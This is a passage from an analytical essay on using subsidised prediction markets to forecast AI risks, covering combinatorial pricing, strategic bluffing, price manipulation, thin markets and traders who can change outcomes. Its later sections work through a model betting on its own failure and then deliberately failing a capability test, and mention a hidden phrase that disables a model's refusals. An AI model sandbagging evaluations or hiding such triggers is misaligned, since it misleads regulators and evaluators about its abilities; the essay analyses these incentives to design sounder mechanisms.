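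Collateral is a less obvious computing problem. The simplest way to make sure that traders can pay is to take a separate deposit for each bet. Suppose the trader in the example also lowers the risk without release from 0.02 to 0.01, and so stands to lose $69.30 if there is an incident without a release. With the deposit for the first bet, the total would be $81.10. But a release either happens or doesn't, so only one of the two bets can lose, and the trader can never lose more than $69.30. Traders with hundreds of conditional bets could have most of their money tied up unnecessarily. To avoid this, the market maker has to find which of the 2^N states would leave each trader worst off. Laskey and colleagues found that earlier designs had mostly ignored this problem. Their software solves it with the same kind of clusters it uses for prices. It easily handled 600 live questions and, in simulations,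 more than 10,000.

### What happened when people traded combinations

Even if the computer can handle all the combinations, there may be too few traders to think about them. *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) describes a laboratory comparison designed around this problem. The experimenters gave people different pieces of information about loosely related yes/no variables. Some groups traded in simple markets with one variable each. Others traded combinations, either through a market maker or in a call market, where all trades happen at fixed moments. The experimenters also had people report alone to a scoring rule, and merged those reports in two ways.

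The smaller version had three people and three variables, which makes seven independent probabilities to estimate. The larger version had six people and eight variables, which makes 256 states, or about 42 probabilities per person. With a market maker, traders don't need to find a trading partner, but someone still has to form an opinion on each probability.

The two government-funded markets, DAGGRE and SciCast, faced the same shortage on a larger scale. DAGGRE ran from September 2011 to May 2013 and kept its network simple. According to Hanson and colleagues, it allowed bets only within clusters of at most about five questions, each with no more than four possible answers. SciCast was larger. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that it had more than 10,000 users and about 800 questions, but only around 200 forecasts a day. That is about one forecast per question every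 four days, before counting the links between questions.

Small payments for taking part in SciCast produced sharp jumps in activity, while badges and thank-you notes made little difference. In November 2014 the organisers began a four-month contest that rewarded accuracy instead of participation. The 15 most successful participants would get $2,250 each to spend at Amazon, and the next 135 would get $225 each.

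IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* credits SciCast with beating its accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%. That figure is the best case rather than the average, and it comes from the project's funder. It also doesn't isolate the effect of conditional bets, so it is weak evidence that the combinatorial part of the market helped.

Conditional forecasts are harder to check than ordinary ones. If the developer doesn't release M, nobody learns whether 20% was a good estimate of the risk after release. When a condition has a 5% chance of coming true, a sponsor needs about twenty forecasts to get one that it can score. This is a problem for using conditional questions as stand-ins for more distant risks.

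### What changes when the traders are AI systems

The most obvious change with AI traders is that they could consider pairs of questions much faster than people can. SciCast's 800 questions form 319,600 pairs, and at 200 forecasts a day, its users would have needed more than four years to consider each pair once. AI traders could also correct errors worth only a few cents, if the computing costs less than that. Most pairs will turn out to be unrelated, but a sponsor might reasonably pay to find the few that are related.

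Approximate pricing is also riskier when AI systems can search for errors with little effort. Hanson observed that patterns in the pricing errors might be hard to find, and that the gains might not repay the effort. That was somewhat reassuring for human traders with limited time, but an AI system that can test thousands of bet combinations overnight may well find the effort worthwhile. The sponsor's subsidy would then reward traders for finding faults in the software rather than facts about M. Exact pricing on a limited set of bets looks safer for a market with AI traders, even though it leaves out some connections.

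The AI systems may also contradict themselves. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's answers depend partly on which line of reasoning it starts, so its answers to linked questions in separate conversations may well not fit together. Suppose a model says that release has a 50% chance, and that an incident has a 20% chance after release and a 2% chance otherwise. Those answers imply an 11% chance of an incident overall, but in another conversation the model says 5%.

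A combinatorial market keeps its prices consistent even when a trader's answers are not. If the model enters its first three answers, the market shows an 11% chance of an incident. If it then enters 5% for the overall chance, the market scales down the probability of every state with an incident, and the chance of an incident after release falls from 20% to 9.6%. A regulator reading that price would see about half the risk the model had reported earlier. Unless other traders correct it, the price depends on which question the model answered last.

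A sponsor can test for such contradictions before letting a model trade. The method is to treat the model's answers as prices and calculate how much an arbitrageur, a trader who profits from inconsistent prices without taking any risk, could be sure of making. Suppose two answers imply probabilities p and q for the same event, and each is the price in its own LMSR. The arbitrageur buys where the price is low and sells where it is high until the two agree. The best meeting point is the one Hanson identified for overlapping market makers, a geometric mean of the two distributions, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The profit is then the same whether or not the event happens:

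guaranteed profit = −2b log[√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))].

With b = 100, the profit is $1.27 for the answers of 11% and 5%. It would be $18.40 if a model said 60% in one conversation and 20% in another, and zero if the answers agreed.

The same calculation applies to real exchanges, many of which price linked contracts separately. On those exchanges, a contradiction between two prices lasts until someone makes the trades that correct it, and fees or a shortage of offers can make those trades unprofitable. A contradiction between linked prices is therefore weaker evidence of confused beliefs than a contradiction between one model's own answers.

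The test is especially useful for questions about AI risk because it needs no outcome. A sponsor can run it today on a thousand linked questions, including ones about incidents that may not happen for years, and exclude or retrain the models that lose the most to the arbitrageur. But it only detects inconsistency among a model's answers. A model whose estimates of the chance of an incident were ten times too low with a release, without one, and overall would lose nothing to the arbitrageur.

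## When does a trader profit by hiding or misstating what it knows?

The LMSR is guaranteed to reward honesty only if a trader trades once. A trader with several turns may earn more by not trading at first, or by pushing the price the wrong way and profiting from the correction. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov, Hanson and colleagues, 2010) works out when this happens.

A trader always does best to be honest on its last turn, because it can no longer profit from misleading others. On earlier turns, the best choice depends on how the traders' private information is related. The analysis assumes that traders are risk-neutral, share a common prior and care only about profit in the market, so it excludes traders who gain from the price itself. Its focus is on equilibria, sets of strategies in which no trader can gain by changing only its own.

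### Two halves of a task

Suppose a contract pays $1 if model M can complete a task with two parts, such as finding a software flaw and writing code that exploits it. Trader A has privately tested M on the first part, and trader B has privately tested it on the second. M has a 50% chance of being able to do each part, independently of the other, so the price opens at 0.25. A trades, then B, then A again, with b = 100.

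If A trades honestly on its first turn, it moves the price to 0.50 when M can do the first part and to 0 when M can't, and earns $21.60 on average. B can then settle the question and earn an average of $34.70, and A has nothing left to add. If A instead leaves the price unchanged on its first turn, B makes the $21.60 trade and A makes the $34.70 one.

A could also bluff. Suppose M failed the first part, so A knows the contract is worthless. A would earn a certain $28.80 by selling honestly. Instead, A buys until the price reaches 0.50, as if M had passed, and loses $40.50 on that trade. If M can do the second part, B raises the price further, and A then profits by selling until it falls to 0. If B trusted A completely, B would raise the price to 1, and A's profit from selling it back down to 0 would be unlimited.

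B should expect this and be more careful. Chen and colleagues solved a version of the game with coin flips, in which A must either be honest or pretend to have good news. With the numbers used here, A bluffs a third of the time when M has failed the first part, and B never raises the price above 0.75. Bluffing earns A no more than honesty would when M has failed, but A benefits when M has passed, because B no longer fully trusts the rise in price and leaves A something to earn on the last turn.

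| A's first turn | A's average profit | B's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | $21.60 | $34.70 |
| Honest or bluffing, as above | $28.80 | $27.50 |
| Silent | $34.70 | $21.60 |

A earns the most by staying silent. Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (2013), proved that when traders hold independent information and the number of turns is fixed, in every equilibrium each trader reveals nothing until the traders who finish earlier have had their last turn. Their proof assumes that each trader's information always matters. That assumption fails in this example, because a failure on one part makes the other part irrelevant, but silence is still an equilibrium.

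The final price still reflects everything the traders know, but a regulator who checks the price halfway through the month may learn nothing. The problem is worse if trading has no fixed last turn. Chen and colleagues show that, in that case, no equilibrium reveals all the information within a finite number of trades.

Gao and colleagues report that a 2010 laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami confirmed the predictions when the human participants knew the order of trading in advance.

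### Two tests of one ability

Now suppose the contract pays if M has a single ability, and M is equally likely to have it or not. A and B each run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Their results are independent given the outcome, so A's result helps predict B's only because we don't know whether M has the ability. The two results agree 68% of the time.

An honest first trade is now worth $19.30 on average and an honest second trade $12.60, so A prefers to go first. Bluffing is worse than going second. If A's test was positive and A lowers the price to 0.20 instead of raising it to 0.80, A expects to do $83.20 worse on that trade, and correcting the price after B has reacted recovers only $56.00 on average.

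Chen and colleagues proved that with information of this kind, honest trading at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium of a market with a fixed number of turns, however many traders take part. The reason is easiest to see with two traders. A's last trade always brings the price to the pooled estimate, so the traders' combined profit is fixed, and A earns most by leaving B as little as possible. B's expected profit is

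b[H(B's result given A's trade) − H(B's result given the outcome)],

where H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier to price combinatorial markets. A can affect only the first term. By trading honestly, A makes B's result as predictable as possible, and B then has less to add. With the two-part task it is the other way round. B's result is worth more once everyone knows that M can do the first part.

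### Paying less for later trades

The 2010 paper includes a remedy for delay that Dimitrov and Sami proposed. The sponsor multiplies gains and losses by a factor below 1 that shrinks as trading goes on. If the factor for A's second trade in the two-part example were 0.6, A would earn $20.80 by waiting, less than the $21.60 from honesty.

Some bluffing can still occur under the discount. But Dimitrov and Sami proved that when two traders with independent information take turns indefinitely, the gap between the price and the pooled estimate, measured by relative entropy, shrinks exponentially in every equilibrium. The proof excludes cases in which neither trader's information has any value on its own.

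Discounting also has a drawback for a sponsor who expects news while the market is open. A trader who runs a useful new test of M in the third week would earn less for it than for the same test in the first week, even though nobody had withheld information.

### Substitutes and complements

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gave a more general account. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. The two tests of one ability are substitutes, and the two halves of a task are complements. "Worth" means the expected improvement in the forecaster's score, so the same two pieces can be substitutes under one scoring rule but not another.

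If traders' pieces of information are substitutes in a strong sense that also covers partial and noisy hints, traders rush to reveal them in every equilibrium. If they are complements in the same strong sense, traders delay as long as they can. The converses also hold. For example, if the information is not strong substitutes, there is some order of trading in which rushing is not an equilibrium.

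Real information is often a mixture. For example, two evaluators might both know M's score on a public test, while each holds half of the evidence about a hidden flaw. There is much less theory for such cases. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) notes that even adding a fourth trade, in which B trades again after A, could require new methods.

Chen and Waggoner proved that no scoring rule can turn some kinds of information into substitutes. The logarithmic rule still has an advantage over Brier's quadratic rule, because results that are independent given the outcome are always substitutes under the logarithmic rule but may not be under the quadratic one. In Chen and Waggoner's counterexample, an event has a 90% prior probability and two tests are each right 80% of the time. One test result against the event leaves it more likely than not, but two don't, so under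 the quadratic rule a trader would rather go second. Questions about rare AI incidents have similarly lopsided priors.

### Does the price get there in the end?

Delay matters less if the price reaches the right value before anyone has to use it. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) proved that for a broad class of contracts, called separable, the price converges in every equilibrium to the value implied by the traders' pooled information. The proof assumes that traders start with a common prior and take an unlimited number of turns before a fixed closing time. The result holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, with or without discounting, and even if traders bluff along the way. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* tests this result with language models.

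A contract is non-separable if, under some prior, all the traders are certain to reach the same estimate from their private information even though their pooled information would give a different one. If no prior has this effect, the contract is separable. Whenever the price of a separable contract is wrong, at least one trader might have a reason to change it.

The proof uses a hypothetical observer who knows the traders' strategies but otherwise sees only the prices. The observer's beliefs must eventually converge. If they converged while the contract's value was still in doubt, separability would imply that some trader could expect to profit from correcting the price, and that this expected profit would not shrink to zero as the market neared its close. A trader who never took it would not be maximising profit, so this can't be an equilibrium.

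The contract on the two-part task is separable. So is a contract on whether M solves at least 60% of a task set when each trader knows M's results on a different batch of tasks, because the payoff depends only on the sum of the numbers solved in each batch. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists or give a rate of convergence.

### When both traders are stuck at 0.50

Suppose M's developer has built a system from two components, a planner and a program that carries out the plans. Each component uses message format 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the system works only if the formats match. Trader A knows the planner's format, and trader B knows the other component's. The contract pays if the system works.

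Whichever format A has seen, the other component is equally likely to match it or not, so A's estimate is 0.50, and so is B's for the same reason. The price also opens at 0.50, so nobody expects to profit by moving it, although A and B could settle the question by sharing what they had seen. A could hint at the planner's format with a small trade, but B would then collect the full $69.30 for settling the question, and A would get nothing.

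This failure depends on an exactly balanced prior. If each component had a 51% chance of using format 1, A's estimate would be 0.51 or 0.49, and an honest trade would reveal the format. Ostrovsky notes that for almost any prior, a market scoring rule pools traders' information even in non-separable contracts, as long as traders don't randomise their strategies. But with b = 100, A's honest trade would earn about two cents, which may not cover the cost of trading.

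Changing the scoring rule wouldn't help, because Chen and Waggoner show that matching signals like these are complements under every rule. Adding contracts might help. In a combinatorial market that also covered each component's format, A could profit by betting on the planner's format and B by betting on the other program's, and the price of a match would adjust to those bets. Ostrovsky's results suggest that the market would pool traders' information if they could bet on every possible state. But the sponsor would have to know in advance which components matter and be able to find out which formats they used.

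### What the theorem needs to know about the traders

Whether a contract is separable depends on exactly what each trader knows, and a sponsor seldom has that information. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2026) gives an example in which a contract pays 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. One trader knows whether the payoff is even or odd. The other knows whether it is one of the extreme values (0 or 3) or one of the middle ones (1 or 2). Both always estimate 1.5, so the price stays there. If the first trader instead knew whether the payoff was at least 2, its estimate would depend on what it had seen, and trading would begin.

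Only two types of contract are separable regardless of what the traders know. The first pays one amount in a single state and a different amount in all the others. The second pays its highest amount in one state, its lowest in another, and the same amount in between in all the rest.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev's remedy is to let traders buy more information. Suppose the true payoff in the example is 0 and the first trader buys a noisy clue that makes 0 more likely. That trader lowers the price to 1.2. The second trader can work out from this that the payoff must be 0, and moves the price there without buying anything. Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that if a contract pays a different amount in every state, sufficiently cheap information guarantees that the price converges to the true payoff in every equilibrium, whoever is trading. Information is easier to make cheap enough when AI systems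 can test M for a few cents a time.

Making information cheap does not fully solve the problem with the contract on matching formats. Unless clues are free, there are priors under which both traders agree on a price very close to 0 or 1 and neither finds another clue worth buying. The remaining doubt may be small, but for serious incidents the sponsor wants to measure small probabilities. A market could stall at 1% when the traders' pooled information would have shown the true risk to be far higher.

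Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unclear odds, can also stop a market from pooling traders' information, even when the contract is separable. Galanis and Mikhalishchev cite earlier work by Galanis and others that found this in theory and in an experiment. A stricter condition on contracts solves the problem.

### Models that know much the same things

Models trained on similar text probably have overlapping information, which makes them more like the two testers of one ability than the two holders of half a task. That should favour early, honest trading. If all the models have identical information, the first to trade takes the whole profit, so none of them gains by waiting.

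But the sponsor also learns less. If A and B share a single test result, the first trade is worth $19.30 and the second is worth nothing. With two separate tests, the trades are worth $31.90 together, and when both tests are positive the price rises to 0.94 instead of stopping at 0.80.

Most groups of models will fall somewhere in between. If they share some mistakes, their information isn't independent given the outcome, and Chen and colleagues' guarantee of honesty no longer applies. Gao and colleagues found that honest trading can still be an equilibrium, but only for some patterns of overlap.

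A sponsor can make the models' knowledge more varied by giving them different documents or tools. This adds to the information that trading can reveal, but it can also turn the models' information from substitutes into complements, which gives them a reason to wait. A simple precaution is to allow each model only one trade, in an order the sponsor chooses. A model that cares about its winnings then has no reason to bluff, because it has no later trade from which to profit. The sponsor would also have to make sure that no two traders share their winnings, because two copies of a model with a common account could trade one after the other, as if one model had two trades.

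## How easily can a price be pushed away from the evidence, and what do thin markets change?

A trader who bluffs or stays silent may still be trying to make money in the market, but other traders care more about the price itself. Suppose a contract pays $1 if M passes the hazardous-skill test, where a pass is a warning sign. The evidence puts the chance at 80%, and the contract trades at 80 cents. M's developer wants a regulator to see a lower figure, so it sells contracts until the price falls to 30 cents, without tampering with M or the test. This is price manipulation, which means trading to move the price for a reason other than profit in the market.

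### What a false price costs

Under the LMSR with b = 100, the developer loses 100 log(0.80/0.30) = $98.10 if M passes and gains 100 log(0.70/0.20) = $125.30 if M fails. Its expected loss is

0.80 × 98.1 − 0.20 × 125.3 = $53.40,

which is b times the relative entropy between the true probability and the false price. Whoever pushes the price back to 80 cents takes the opposite position and expects to gain $53.40. The sponsor's total bill doesn't change, because the two payments cancel. If nobody corrects the price, the sponsor expects to pay $53.40 less than it would have paid for an accurate one.

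The developer will make this push if the lower figure is worth more to it than $53.40, unless it expects somebody to correct the price. Let V be the value of the lower figure to the developer, and c the chance that an informed trader corrects the price before the regulator looks. The developer bears the expected loss either way but gets V only if the false price survives, so it pushes when

(1 − c)V > 53.40.

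Even with a 90% chance of correction, the lower figure only has to be worth $534, a trivial sum for a company about to release a commercial model.

Smaller distortions are much cheaper, and so are distortions of small risks. The table shows four pushes with b = 100.

| True chance | False price | Loss if the event happens | Gain if it doesn't | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | $6.50 | $22.30 | $0.70 |
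| 0.80 | 0.50 | $47.00 | $91.60 | $19.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | $98.10 | $125.30 | $53.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | $160.90 | $8.50 | $8.40 |

The last row is worrying for questions about serious incidents. A developer could make a 10% risk look like a 2% risk for $8.40 on average, although it would lose much more if the incident happened.

Because the first cent of distortion costs almost nothing, a developer with any stake in the price has a reason to push it at least slightly. If the developer gains v dollars for each unit by which the price falls, it stops at the price q where

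b(p − q) / [q(1 − q)] = v.

With p = 0.80, b = 100 and a gain of just $1 per percentage point (v = 100), the developer pushes the price down to 0.55. A sponsor could make this more expensive by raising b. Keeping the price within one percentage point of 0.80 would take a b of about 1,660, and the sponsor could lose up to $1,150 if the market opened at 0.50. If each percentage point were worth $10,000 to the developer, the sponsor would have to risk about $11.5 million. A sponsor seems unlikely to risk that much on one question, so in practice other traders have to correct the price.

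### Can manipulators improve the price?

Hanson and several co-authors have argued that manipulators do less harm than people fear, because the money they lose goes to the traders who correct the price. Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested this in a laboratory in 2006. Half the traders got one clue about an asset's value and half got another, and the two clues together were enough to work it out. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price. The others knew that these traders had a reason to raise the price and allowed for it, and the manipulation had no effect, according to the summary in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011).

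*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price near a target and whose loss grows with the square of the price's distance from it. Other traders don't know the exact target, but they know its average and adjust for that, so the average target has no effect on prices. Their remaining uncertainty about the target makes the manipulator's trades partly random to them, which gives informed traders more errors to profit from. Traders then have a stronger reason to become informed, and the price can be more accurate on average than without the manipulator.

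Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, point out that this result doesn't apply to market scoring rules, which are Hanson's own market design, and that it assumes traders know how the manipulator's target varies. They analyse a market scoring rule with one honest trader and one manipulator who doesn't care about money, each trading once. A manipulator who trades last can set any price, but one who trades first has to convince the other trader that it is honest, and its success depends on how suspicious that trader is.

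Suppose M is equally likely to pass or fail, and the traders have private tests that are right 80% of the time. Trader A lowers the price from 0.50 to 0.20, as an honest trader would after a test that M failed. Trader B's own test suggests that M will pass. If B is sure that A is honest, the two tests cancel and B returns the price to 0.50. If B knows that A is a manipulator with no information, B ignores A's trade and raises the price to 0.80. If B believed before A's trade that A had a 10% chance of being a manipulator, B raises the price to 0.58. If that chance was 50%, B raises it to 0.73.

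Suspicion therefore limits the damage, but it also makes B discount honest information. If A did see M fail, B's 0.73 is much too high. People who read the price can be too suspicious as well. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports experiments in which suspicion of manipulation led managers to rely too little on prices, even when nobody was manipulating them.

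Deck and colleagues ran a harsher laboratory test than the earlier ones. Eight traders each received a clue that was right two times in three, and onlookers used the market to bet on the outcome. In most rounds, a manipulator who knew the outcome joined the trading with a third of all the money. The manipulator's pay depended only on how badly the onlookers bet, so trading losses didn't reduce it. With the same amount of money and no manipulator, the correlation between average prices and the best estimate from the pooled clues was 0.59. In the manipulation session it was 0.02, and inexperienced onlookers bet worse than if they had guessed.

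The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70% of the rounds they took part in, so a sponsor can't assume that manipulation will always be expensive. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each type and designed the test to favour the manipulator. But a developer with a commercial release at stake looks more like their manipulator than like a student with a small bonus. Deck and colleagues also found that outstanding offers to buy and sell stayed informative after prices no longer were, but an LMSR market has no such offers for a regulator to inspect.

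### What happened in 817 real markets

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested price manipulation on Manifold, a website where users bet in its own currency. At the time, users could donate their winnings to charity but not withdraw them as cash. The researchers chose 817 yes/no markets, many of them about politics, war or AI, and randomly divided them into three groups. They raised the price by five percentage points in one group, lowered it by five in another, and left the third alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

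The gap between the raised and lowered groups started at about 10 points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Other traders had therefore undone less than half of the push in two months. Prices recovered much more slowly than in an earlier experiment on racetrack betting, where the effect of large bets that were later cancelled seemed to disappear within about 20 minutes.

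Other traders undid more of the push in busier markets. Where somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours, they undid about half of it within a week, compared with 19% in markets without a recent trade. They undid 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in markets with fewer. They also undid 47% on questions that appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, and 23% on other questions, perhaps because traders who could see another estimate relied less on Manifold's price. The last two differences were only marginally significant, and since Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random, something else about the markets may explain all three differences.

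Prices may recover slowly partly because traders take the price as evidence and change their beliefs to match it. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a push never wore off if traders fully adopted the market price as their own belief. Even when traders ignored the price as evidence, only about 40% of the push wore off, because cautious traders with different opinions each adjusted only a limited amount.

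The tiny rewards for correcting prices probably mattered too. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost them more than about $2 to move. In a market near 50%, a trader who was certain the original price was right could expect to earn at most about ten cents by restoring it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small pushes than about large ones. A follow-up used 110 markets where users could exchange the currency for dollars. The stakes were slightly larger, with an average trade of $15.72 and a push of four points. Prices seemed to recover faster, but the effect was still visible after six days.

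AI traders might plausibly correct small errors that people ignore, if checking a price costs them less than a cent. But automated programs already did much of the trading on Manifold, and the effects of the pushes on prices still lasted. A program that looks for contradictions between prices can't correct a false price unless it has independent evidence about the event.

### Traders with most of the money

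In 2024 a French bettor put $45 million on Donald Trump to win the US presidential election and temporarily raised his odds on Polymarket. Trump won, so a large bet that moves the price isn't necessarily a mistake or an attempt to mislead. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and simulates what happens when a rich trader is wrong. Each simulated market has one rich trader whose belief never changes and 100 ordinary traders who keep receiving noisy but unbiased information.

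Their analysis gives a simple formula for the price once it settles:

price error = rich trader's share of the money × rich trader's own error.

If the true chance is 80% and a trader with 40% of the money insists on 30%, the price settles at about 60%. In the simulations, a rich trader who overvalued the contract by ten points needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error, or about 67 times as much as the average ordinary trader had. The error could last longer when other traders learned slowly or copied the price, though mild copying made little difference. When everybody copied completely, the price recovered slowly and swung back and forth.

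A 40% share would be very expensive on a large exchange. In a small market where independent evaluators have $1,500 between them, a developer could reach that share with $1,000. The simulation also matches orders instead of using an LMSR. Its ordinary traders always have independent information centred on the truth, so it assumes that people who can correct the price are present.

Smart and colleagues suggest limiting the size of trades or budgets, as some older exchanges did, but limits also restrict the traders who would correct a manipulated price. With b = 100, restoring the price from 0.30 to 0.80 takes $125.30, more than the $98.10 the developer needed to lower it. A trader limited to $50 could raise it only to 0.58. A developer could also avoid a limit by trading through many accounts, each run by a copy of the same AI system.

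Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far each trade can move the price. Honest traders can usually move the price to match their beliefs in a few trades, while a manipulator pretending to have extreme information needs more. The sponsor can stop the market once the honest traders have finished. In simulations, this reduced the distortion when traders didn't suspect a manipulator, but it still depends on having honest traders with information to reveal.

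### One informed trader

A thin market has so few informed traders that errors in the price may go uncorrected. Trading on prediction markets reached nearly $64 billion in 2025 (Lux and Sapozhnikov, *The Wisdom of the Crowds*, 2026), but a market on whether one model passes one test might still attract only a handful of people.

In the classic thin-market problem, which Hanson raised in 1990, one person knows something that others don't, and nobody sensible will trade with them. Raising the offer doesn't help. If an evaluator who has tested M offers 60 cents for a contract that everyone else would value at 50, potential sellers should conclude that it is probably worth more than 60, and the same reasoning applies to any higher offer.

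A subsidised market maker solves this part of the problem. An evaluator who puts M's chance of passing at 80% can buy from the sponsor's program until the price rises from 0.50 to 0.80.

Suppose that the only informed trader is M's developer, which would prefer a low price. If it trades honestly, it raises the price from 0.50 to 0.80 and expects to earn $19.30. If it instead lowers the price to 0.30, it expects to lose $34.10, which again leaves it $53.40 worse off than honest trading. The developer can also choose not to trade, which leaves the price at 0.50 and forgoes only the $19.30. It would prefer this to trading honestly if keeping the price at 0.50 rather than 0.80 is worth more than $19.30 to it, and a regulator would have no suspicious trade to find.

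No one else has a reason to correct the price in either case. The argument that manipulation attracts traders who correct it depends on another trader knowing that the price is wrong, and for some facts about a model's internals, no such trader may exist. For example, the developer might know that a particular phrase switches off M's refusals to help with dangerous requests. Outside testers who don't know the phrase would see M refuse, honestly conclude that it can't pass, and sell. The market maker would make it easy for them to trade, but their trades would push the price further from the truth.

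### Who would be the informed minority?

Even large exchanges seem to depend on relatively few well-informed traders. Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung studied $13.76 billion of trading on Polymarket by 1.72 million accounts between 2023 and 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that about 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. LeCompte (2026), summarising the work in *Wisdom of a Few?*, adds that 44% of the skilled traders remained skilled in data outside the original sample. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although more than half did not repeat their success.

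On Polymarket, 3% of accounts is still more than 50,000. The Manifold markets in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment had an average of 27 traders when the researchers pushed the price, so 3% would be less than one person. A sponsor with a small market can't count on a few experts turning up by chance, so it has to identify and recruit them.

The developer's staff would usually know the most about M, but their employer may want a particular price and could forbid them to trade against it. Independent evaluators have less reason to want a low price. However, they may need the developer's permission to test M, and confidentiality agreements could prevent them from betting on what they find.

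Sibling models, which the developer trained from the same starting model as M or on much of the same data, might share a hidden ability with M. Testing a sibling could therefore reveal something that ordinary tests of M miss. But the developer may be the only one able to run the siblings, and the siblings may also share M's errors.

A sponsor worried about manipulation should therefore make sure that at least one trader has good access to M, enough money to move the price and no income that depends on the developer. If only one such trader exists, the sponsor could pay that trader directly under a proper scoring rule and publish the trader's probability, which would leave the developer no market price to manipulate.

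## What happens when a trader can change the outcome it bets on?

M has better access to itself than any other trader does, but it also takes the test. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the trader can't influence the event, and M can influence it a great deal. M can always fail a task on purpose, even though it may not be able to solve a hard one by deciding to. This allows outcome manipulation, in which a trader changes the event itself, and not just the price, so that its bet pays off.

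### A model that bets on its own failure

Take the contract on whether M solves at least 60% of task set T, with b = 100 and an opening price of 0.50. M would clear the bar 90% of the time if it tried. An honest trade takes the price to 0.90 and earns an average of

0.90 × 58.8 − 0.10 × 160.9 = $36.80.

M could instead sell until the price falls to 0.05 and then answer enough questions wrongly. That earns a certain profit of 100 log(0.95/0.50) = $64.20.

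M's forecast of 0.05 is very accurate about what M will do, because M goes on to fail the test. A sponsor who checked M's calibration over fifty such contracts would find it close to perfect, and might conclude that M can't do tasks that are easy for it.

Under the LMSR, an honest trader who starts from a price of 0.50 has an expected profit of b(log 2 − H), where H is the entropy of the outcome. Profit therefore depends on how predictable the outcome is, and a model that always fails earns as much as one that always succeeds. Since M can guarantee its failure but not its success, it can often expect to earn more by betting on failure and then failing deliberately.

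| Chance that M succeeds if it tries | Honest trade from 0.50 | Deliberate failure from 0.50 | Deliberate failure when the price already equals M's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $0 | $64.20 | $64.20 |
| 0.70 | $8.20 | $64.20 | $115.30 |
| 0.90 | $36.80 | $64.20 | $225.10 |
| 0.99 | $63.70 | $64.20 | $455.40 |

The last column is the most worrying. If other traders have correctly worked out that M has a 90% chance, M earns nothing by agreeing with them and $225.10 by proving them wrong. Most of that money comes from the traders who judged M's ability correctly and raised the price from 0.50 to 0.90, who lose $160.90. After a few such losses, they would probably stop trading or start forecasting M's bets instead of its abilities.

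Causing a rare event is especially profitable. If a contract on a serious incident trades at 2 cents, a trader able to cause the incident could buy until the price reached 95 cents and make $386.10. All of this assumes that an AI system cares about its winnings, which is a separate question. But evaluators already worry that models may deliberately underperform on tests, and letting M trade would add a payment for doing so.

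### Paying for success as well as accuracy

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) treat the problem generally in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. Their examples are a market on terrorist attacks, which might encourage an attack, and a company's internal market on a product launch, which might encourage sabotage. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives traders no reason to act against the sponsor's interests, and they characterise all the proper scoring rules that have this property.

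A simple way to remove M's incentive to fail is to pay it a bonus for success. The bonus doesn't depend on M's report, so it doesn't change which report is best for a model that tries. It has to be large enough that M never gains by failing. If M can set the price anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95, the worst case is a price of 0.05, where M makes $64.20 by failing and loses $230.30 by succeeding. The bonus must therefore be at least about $294, more than four times the $69.30 that the sponsor could otherwise lose. If M could report any probability, no finite bonus would be enough under the logarithmic rule, because the penalty for succeeding after a report near zero has no limit. A finite bonus would be enough under a quadratic rule, because the penalty is bounded.

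In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) studied the same conflict among software engineers. A worker who has forecast ten days for a task can make the forecast come true by finishing in six and not reporting it until the tenth. They add a term to the score that falls as the completion time rises, steeply enough that finishing sooner always gives the worker a higher score. They also considered collusion, in which a manager forecasts a long job and the worker takes exactly that long. Preventing this requires that the pair's combined score never rise with the completion time. A sponsor would need a similar condition for M and its developer if both could trade.

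The cost grows with the number of traders who can interfere. Shi and colleagues proved that with n traders, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost the sponsor on the order of n times as much as one without this protection. In the example above, if ten engineers were trading and each could make M fail, each would need a $294 bonus as a reason not to. One estimate of one test score would then cost $2,940 in bonuses.

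### Traders who decide the result together

Sometimes traders control how a market is resolved rather than the event itself. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das analyse two traders who each receive a private clue, trade once in turn under a market scoring rule, and then vote on the outcome. The contract pays the average of their votes. On the prediction platform Augur, people who report an outcome can also bet on it. The same could happen in a market on M if the sponsor used AI models to grade M's answers and let the graders trade.

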